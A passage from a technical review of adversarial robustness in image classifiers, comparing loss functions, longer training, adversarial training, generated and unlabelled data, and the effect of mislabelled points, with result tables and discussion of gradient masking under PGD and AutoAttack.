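In an experiment on two spiral-shaped classes, squared error gave a smoother boundary than cross-entropy and followed the true classes best in a region with few training points. A better loss should behave this way if the sparse-data explanation is right, though the experiment was only in two dimensions.

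For images, they gave each class a target point, with all the points equally far apart on a sphere, and trained the network to output the target of the correct class. They used standard architectures, ran every setting five times and changed little apart from the loss. The table gives average accuracy (%). The allowed pixel change is on the 0–255 scale, and WRN is a wide residual network.

| Dataset and network | Loss | Clean | PGD, 2 | AutoAttack, 2 | AutoAttack, 4 |
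| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 2.74 | 0 |
| | Squared error | 95.04 | 30.53 | 4.10 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0 |
| | Squared error | 95.02 | 37.47 | 5.37 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | 0.99 | under 0.1 |
| | Squared error | 78.91 | 13.76 | 3.67 | 0.16 |
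| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0 |
| | Squared error | 79.65 | 6.48 | 2.73 | under 0.1 |

Squared error adds little accuracy under AutoAttack, although it looks like a substantial defence under PGD. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, it raises accuracy by 36 points under PGD and by 5 under AutoAttack, the largest of the four AutoAttack gains. At a change of 8, the usual size in CIFAR-10 benchmarks, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network in the table to zero.

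Extreme confidence can't easily explain why PGD failed here, because squared error keeps the outputs near fixed targets. With ten classes, a perfectly fitted image scores 1 for its own class and −1/9 for each of the others. If the attack turns these scores into probabilities with softmax, the correct class gets about 25% and each wrong class about 8%. The gradient then pushes the image towards all nine wrong classes equally, which is an inefficient way to reach any of them.

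Attacks that maximise squared error don't work well either. Hu and colleagues point out that increasing the distance from the target may only rescale the output, which leaves the prediction unchanged. They suggest that this may help defend against attacks, but an attacker can choose a different loss, so the advantage is an example of gradient masking.

### Losses that make features compact

In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) considered the density of training examples in the space of last-layer features instead of the space of images. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so cross-entropy doesn't make the features of a class gather anywhere in particular, and they can keep spreading outwards as the loss falls. They argued that a robust classifier needs many training examples close together, and that a different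 loss could provide this density without new data.

Their loss fixes one centre μ for each class before training and pulls every feature vector φ towards the centre of its class:

½ · ‖φ − μ_y‖²

The centres all have length 10 and point in directions as far apart as possible. As the loss approaches zero, the features of each class concentrate in a smaller and smaller ball.

On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues' loss hardly changed clean accuracy (92.7%, against 92.9% for cross-entropy). With pixel changes of up to 8, accuracy after 50 steps of PGD was 24.8%, against 3.6% for cross-entropy. To check for masking, they rewrote PGD to attack their loss and also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. SPSA left 57% accuracy with small samples and 37% with its largest, so it was never stronger than PGD, and they concluded that the robustness was real.

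Croce and Hein re-tested a network that was trained with this loss and had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. The cross-entropy attack alone left it at 89.48%, about four points below the clean accuracy of 93.52%.

The fixed centres explain that last figure. A feature vector exactly at its centre has an inner product of 100 with that centre and about −11 with each of the other nine. If these products serve as logits, the gap is 111, and e^(−111) is smaller than the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number, so successful training makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero.

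Rewriting PGD to maximise the new loss avoided this, but it brought back the difficulty that Hu and colleagues described. Moving a feature vector straight outwards from its centre raises the loss without bringing the vector closer to another class. Pang and colleagues also ran a version aimed at a chosen wrong class, which left accuracy at 26.6%. The attack that brought accuracy to zero tried nine wrong classes per image and adjusted its step size.

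The failure is evidence against the idea that sparse features cause fragility. Crowding the training images' features together constrains the network only at those images. The features of an image that differs slightly from all of them could still land near the wrong centre.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) also aim for compact features in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They train a network one layer at a time, with a loss at each layer that combines cross-entropy with a term that holds the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value, slightly above 1. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the resulting networks lost accuracy more slowly than an ordinarily trained one as attacks grew stronger. But the main comparison used Gaussian noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method, which are weaker tests than those Pang and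 colleagues' network had passed before AutoAttack broke it.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is a milder change that keeps cross-entropy but softens its targets. If 10% of the target probability is split equally among nine wrong classes, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 81, or about 4.4. The logits then stop growing, so an attacker can still use the cross-entropy gradient.

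Label smoothing does not force the boundary away from the data. With single points at −1 and +1, it sets the slope at the boundary but leaves the boundary at 0, where cross-entropy also puts it. Adding a positive point at +5 makes the result slightly worse, because smoothing with 10% on the wrong class penalises the large logit gap there and moves the boundary to 0.23, off the midpoint between −1 and +1. Squared error on the logit gap has the same fault to a greater degree and puts the boundary at 0.5.

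This fits the small gain of 1.6 percentage points that Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured in adversarially trained networks.

### Longer training and second-order optimisers

Haldar and colleagues kept cross-entropy and changed how long and how well the optimiser minimises it. In their theory, training stops long before the network has learned the low-variance directions that a robust boundary depends on. If so, robustness should keep improving after the training loss appears to have converged, and it should improve faster with an optimiser that uses curvature.

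Haldar and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images for 1,000 passes through the data, with ten runs per setting. They compared Adam with Adam plus KFAC, an approximation to the inverse of the curvature matrix that is practical to compute. The training loss was close to zero after about ten passes, but accuracy under PGD kept rising for hundreds more. It rose faster with KFAC, reaching about 80% on MNIST and 40% on Fashion-MNIST for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, they used Adam alone for 4,000 passes and reached about 60% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

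By comparison, the preprint cites 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network at the same attack size. The CIFAR-10 figure is above the 44% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scores under AutoAttack. If that result held up, ordinary training would be enough to produce a fairly robust classifier, and the main cause of fragility would be stopping training too early.

The attack was weak, however. It took steps of 2/255 and only as many as would fit into the allowed change, which means four steps at 8/255, with one restart. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed range only if all four steps go the same way. More importantly, gradient masking predicts the same results as the theory:

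- **Robustness that rises after the loss reaches zero.** Past that point, training mainly enlarges the logits. Adam speeds this up because it scales its steps to the recent size of the gradient.
- **A faster rise with second-order training.** For a confident correct answer, the slope of the loss is −(1 − p) and its curvature is p(1 − p). An exact Newton step divides one by the other and raises the logit gap by 1/p, or about 1, every time. A hundred such steps would be enough for the gradient to round to zero. KFAC is only an approximation, but it pushes in the same direction.
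- **No gain with batch normalisation.** This common technique rescales each unit's input to a standard mean and spread. Haldar and colleagues found that networks with it gained no robustness from longer training.

They attribute the last result to batch normalisation favouring solutions that give all training points similar logit gaps, instead of solutions with the widest margin. Logit growth could also explain it. In a four-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by 16. With batch normalisation after each hidden layer, doubling the weights of those layers doesn't change the logits, so they have fewer ways to grow.

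Batch normalisation can't be the general cause of fragility in any case, since Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples before anyone had invented it.

In the preprint, Haldar and colleagues measured robustness only with PGD, so they did not rule out masking. The abstract of the journal version, *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026), repeats the claims about longer training and batch normalisation but mentions no stronger attack. Part of the effect may be real, because the maximum-margin theorem also predicts that margins improve slowly after the loss is near zero. But larger logits alone can produce high accuracy under PGD, as in Walter and colleagues' rescaled network. An attack on logit differences would distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone reports one, the 60% and 80%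 figures are not good evidence that the boundary is far from the data.

### Changing the loss within adversarial training

The clearest gain from a new loss comes from networks that also train on attacked images. Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in this way with each loss and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255:

| PGD steps during training | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
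| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Cross-entropy | 86.87% | 37.08% |
| 3 | Squared error | 87.31% | 40.46% |
| 7 | Cross-entropy | 84.50% | 41.88% |
| 7 | Squared error | 84.52% | 44.76% |

Squared error raises robust accuracy by about three points without lowering clean accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the attack that generated the training images, which the researchers also changed, to one based on the angle between the output and its target. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) likewise reports that a rescaled squared error improves both clean and robust accuracy. Its full recipe adds a cyclic learning rate and training images with parts erased.

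Pang and colleagues' loss did less well in this role. They reported 55.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version, but AutoAttack reduced this to 43.48%, slightly below Mądry and colleagues' cross-entropy network. The two networks differ in other ways, so this isn't a fair comparison of the losses, but it shows no sign of an advantage for Pang and colleagues' loss.

Switching from cross-entropy to squared error improves robustness much less than adversarial training does. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has zero accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 with either loss. Training on attacked images with cross-entropy raises this to 41.88%, and switching to squared error adds another 2.9 points. Without adversarial training, squared error raises accuracy under attack by 1.4 to 5.0 points at 2/255. It may help more against perturbations smaller than 2/255, which Hu and colleagues did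 not test.

Nar and colleagues expected the familiar alternatives to share cross-entropy's defect. They reasoned that when features occupy few dimensions, any loss that adds up terms from single training examples leaves some directions of the weights unpenalised, so the boundary can end up close to the data. The AutoAttack results for squared error agree with that expectation. If they are right, cross-entropy could still be at fault, but the defect would be common to all such losses and so no reason to blame cross-entropy in particular.

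## Experiments that change the data

Researchers can also keep the cross-entropy loss and change the training data. If the decision boundary runs close to real inputs because no data constrain its position, adding labelled points in the gaps should move it away from those inputs.

### Filling the space around each image

Adversarial training adds such points. At each step it attacks the training images, keeps their correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked copies:

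minimise, over the weights, the average of max L(x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ

PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it changes most pixels by the maximum allowed amount. The new points therefore form a shell around each training image.

The slanted boundary from the start of the report, with the logit 3x₁ + 4x₂, shows the effect. Ordinary training never changes the coefficient of x₂. An attack of length 0.5 moves the point (1, 0) to (0.7, −0.4), where the logit is only 0.5 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit has size 0.38. A training step there raises the coefficient of x₁ in proportion to 0.38 × 0.7 and lowers the coefficient of x₂ in proportion to 0.38 × 0.4. The attacked copy of the other point has the same effect, so the boundary turns towards the vertical.

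Haldar and colleagues suggest that the shells increase the data's spread in directions where it was small, so gradient descent learns the low-variance features sooner. They did not test this interpretation.

Thickness can't fully explain why adversarial training works. Random noise also thickens the data in every direction, but Sutton and colleagues found that training on noisy images gave almost no protection. A shell around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3072 corners, and training can visit very few of them. Adversarial training works because the attack keeps choosing points that the current network gets wrong.

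### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training has produced far more robust networks than any change to the loss function. The 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* average 87.5% accuracy on clean images and 53.4% under AutoAttack with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Ordinary networks score about zero under the same attack.

The table compares robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same architecture, where someone has published the ordinary model's accuracy.

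| Dataset and allowed change | Robust models | Average loss of clean accuracy (points) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 41 | 7.9 | 2.2 to 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 | 0.8 to 7.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 10 | 14.0 | 6.9 to 21.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 8.5 | −0.4 to 20.5 |

These comparisons are not controlled, because some of the robust models used extra data and the ordinary accuracies come from many sources with different training recipes. One robust ImageNet model is more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The accuracy lost through robust training also depends on how many images are available for training, as the experiments with generated images show.

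### Why robust learning can need more samples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a training set can be large enough for accurate classification and still too small for robust classification. In its main example, the two classes are normal distributions in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

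One training point is enough for an error rate of 1%. The classifier's weight vector is that point multiplied by its label of ±1. The noise in any single coordinate may be much larger than the signal, but over thousands of coordinates the signal adds up while the noise largely cancels.

An attacker who can change every coordinate by ε undoes this advantage. The noise in the weights does little harm on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can exploit every noisy weight at once. For ε between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼, the number of training points n has these limits, where c and c′ are constants:

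- n ≥ c · ε²√d is enough for a robust error rate of 1%;
- n ≤ c′ · ε²√d / log d leaves every learning method with a robust error rate of almost 50%, when σ is at the top of its range.

To derive the lower limit, suppose θ is random. The training set then gives a best estimate z of θ, and the noise keeps each coordinate of z small, at roughly √n/σ. The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times that. If it is below ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of one class and add it to every input of the other. Given the training set, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Setting √(2 log d) · √n/σ equal to ε gives the rate.

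The theorem doesn't depend on the loss, so cross-entropy is not the cause of the fragility for data like these. The data vary equally in all directions, so the argument doesn't need empty directions either. The perturbation z depends only on the training set, so it works against every classifier trained on that set. This may be one reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

The gap is modest, however, for data the size of a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072). The next table gives approximate error rates at that size for the classifier that averages its training points, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, σ = 4.8 and ε = 0.25.

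| Training points | Error on ordinary inputs | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 17% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.6% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

Five points are enough here instead of one, because ε²√d is only 3.5. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, ε²√d would be seven times as large. Real images need far more extra data than this, so the theorem proves that a gap can exist but doesn't predict its size.

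In a second example, the number of samples needed for robustness depends on the architecture. Each coordinate is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more often than not. A linear classifier again needs roughly √d times as many samples to be robust, up to logarithmic factors. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 is robust after one sample, for any ε below 1, because rounding removes the perturbation. The space between the data points is equally empty for both classifiers, but the rounding classifier has a sensible rule for extending its labels into that space, as nearest-neighbour classifiers did in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments.

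MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, and adding a similar rounding layer let networks reach a given robust accuracy with far fewer training images. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, the layer made no significant difference.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks adversarially on subsets of three datasets. Reaching any given robust accuracy always took more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. The difference was clearest on SVHN, a dataset of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, where clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

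### Unlabelled and generated images

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian example, unlabelled points can supply the extra data that robust learning needs. A classifier trained on the few labelled points labels the rest, and a second classifier trains on all of them. If the first classifier is right 99% of the time, its wrong labels barely shift the average of many points, so the second can be robust with no more true labels than ordinary learning needs.

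The same method, applied to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection, raised robust accuracy by more than five points over the best earlier results. On SVHN, the gain from extra unlabelled images was within one point of the gain from the same images with labels.

Image generators can supply even more data. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied the mix of real CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a diffusion model. They trained the same network adversarially each time and tested it with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255:

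| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A network trained without any real photographs scored about 17 points higher on both measures than one trained only on real photographs. Much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from a shortage of images. Part of this effect may be specific to the type of network used, a vision transformer, which tends to overfit small datasets.

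The gain is surprising because the generator had learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so its output contains no new photographs. The generator adds its own way of filling in between those photographs, which the classifier evidently did not find on its own. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this reading. It uses the diffusion model's internal representations as an extra training signal, which improves both clean and robust accuracy beyond the gain from generated images.

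### Covering the manifold or the space around it

New images fill gaps along the data manifold, while attacked copies fill gaps around existing images, mostly off the manifold. Several experiments vary only one of the two.

In Stutz, Hein and Schiele's experiments with ordinary training, a larger training set reduced test error but barely changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded. Much larger datasets don't seem to protect models either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

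*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a fall of about three percentage points in the success rate of attacks. The attacks were visible alterations, such as geometric masks, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, and none came from a search for the worst small change to each image. The results are therefore evidence about unusual images and don't show how close the decision boundary is to ordinary ones. Larger datasets also tended to go with larger models, and model size had a stronger association with robustness than dataset size did.

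Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on a wide residual network with the CIFAR-10 training images, adding no new ones. The network classified adversarially perturbed training images almost perfectly, but it got only 47% of perturbed test images right, compared with about 87% of clean test images. Filling the space around a training image with perturbed copies therefore protects that image, but much of the protection does not carry over to new images.

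**More images, adversarial training.** The table of generated images shows this comparison. If one pass through the data means 50,000 images in every run, as is usual in this line of work, all the networks trained on the same number of attacked copies. The network with only real images trained on each photograph about 1,000 times, while the one with only generated images trained on each image about once. The same amount of training was therefore spread over different numbers of distinct images.

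Covering the manifold more densely hardly helps by itself, but it helps a great deal when training also covers the surrounding space. This agrees with the sparse-data explanation in one respect: moving the boundary away from the manifold requires data off the manifold.

The extra images probably work by forcing the network to learn a rule that is robust in general, because they are too varied for it to memorise a separate correction for each image. They are less likely to work by filling gaps between the training images. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions. On a 20-dimensional surface, a thousand times as many points reduces the typical spacing only by a factor of 1000^(1/20), or about 1.4, so a new image is still far from its nearest neighbour compared with the size of an attack.

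### What the scaling fits predict

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, using seven versions of the image generators. They then fitted the loss, which combines clean and attacked images, with a formula of the form

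L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of distinct images. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, the second is the loss from having too few images, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E also depend on image quality, so poor images increase both the second term and E.

The fits suggest that when good generated images are available, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, both should be roughly three times as large. Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images but with the same computing power as the previous record holder's 267 million-weight network, scored about one point higher under AutoAttack. The largest run used 500 million training samples and reached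 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

The paper predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best network needed. The prediction is only a rough guide because it extrapolates so far, and it assumes the same kind of network and training method throughout.

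Part of the remaining error comes from the test images themselves. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%. The human study was small, and the judges knew the project, but it suggests that a pixel change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a small image shows.

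If an attack changes an image of a horse so that it looks like a deer, adversarial training still labels it "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create such images, so some points in the shells may have the wrong label.

### The records in 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still tops the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack score of 73.71%. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a slightly higher score, 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy. They used a larger transformer than in the mixing experiment and trained it for 10,000 passes. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard does not include this result.

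On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the leaderboard's best score is 62.12%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% with a network of a billion weights and more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce computation, they trained first on small versions of the images with one-step attacks, then briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks.

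The training loss for the captioned images was the same form of cross-entropy that CLIP uses. The network also beat earlier ones by 13 to 14 points against two kinds of perturbation that its training had not included. Its robustness therefore extends beyond the shells that training filled. The 11.4-point gain over the previous record came from both a larger network and more data, so it doesn't measure the effect of data alone.

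### Wrong labels in dense regions

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and found that classes with closely packed samples tend to have higher robust accuracy, and that adversarial examples are common in low-density regions. They also list mislabelled samples as a cause of fragility, and denser data can make this problem worse.

Suppose 1,000 training points lie evenly along a line of length 1. All belong to class A, but every hundredth one is mislabelled B. A classifier that fits every label, and switches class halfway between neighbours with different labels, gets 1% of the line wrong. About 21% of the line is wrong or within 0.01 of an error. With 10,000 points and the same share of wrong labels, the test error is still 1%, but the whole line is now within 0.01 of an error, so every input has an adversarial example within that distance.

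Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version in 2020. If a finite number of small balls cover a share of the data, and each ball contains a reasonable amount of the data, then with a large enough training set every ball probably contains a mislabelled point. Any classifier that fits all the training labels then makes an error within one ball's diameter of every input in the covered share. In 2022, Paleka and Sanyal extended the result to any data distribution. They also proved that random mislabelling does nearly as much harm as mislabelling the same number of points chosen to do the most harm, and gave evidence that typical real labelling mistakes do less harm.

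When a mislabelled point sits among many correctly labelled ones, the network at first confidently predicts a class that disagrees with its label, and cross-entropy keeps producing a strong gradient on the point until the network fits that label. A flexible network can do this by creating a small island of the wrong class around the point. Mean absolute error produces very little gradient on such a point, so training may leave the wrong label unfitted and the surrounding region intact. Hinge loss and squared error on the logit gap produce gradients at least as strong as cross-entropy's, so switching to either would not prevent the islands.

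It is unclear how much of the fragility of real networks this explains. The theorem assumes that most inputs have mislabelled points close by, but in high dimensions hardly any training points are close. In Gilmer and colleagues' experiment, a typical new point on the inner sphere was about 1.2 from its nearest neighbour, even with 25 million training points. If 1% of those had the wrong label, the nearest mislabelled one would be about 1.3 away, but attacks succeeded at a distance of 0.18. Wrong labels could account for errors that close only if each one disturbed the boundary far beyond its own position. Paleka and Sanyal argue that the kinds of boundary that networks tend to learn amplify the damage from wrong labels.

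When Sanyal and colleagues added wrong labels to MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that fitted those labels became easier to attack. They also found mislabelled images in the original datasets, and adversarially trained networks did not fit some of them. But removing wrong labels was not enough to make ordinary networks robust.
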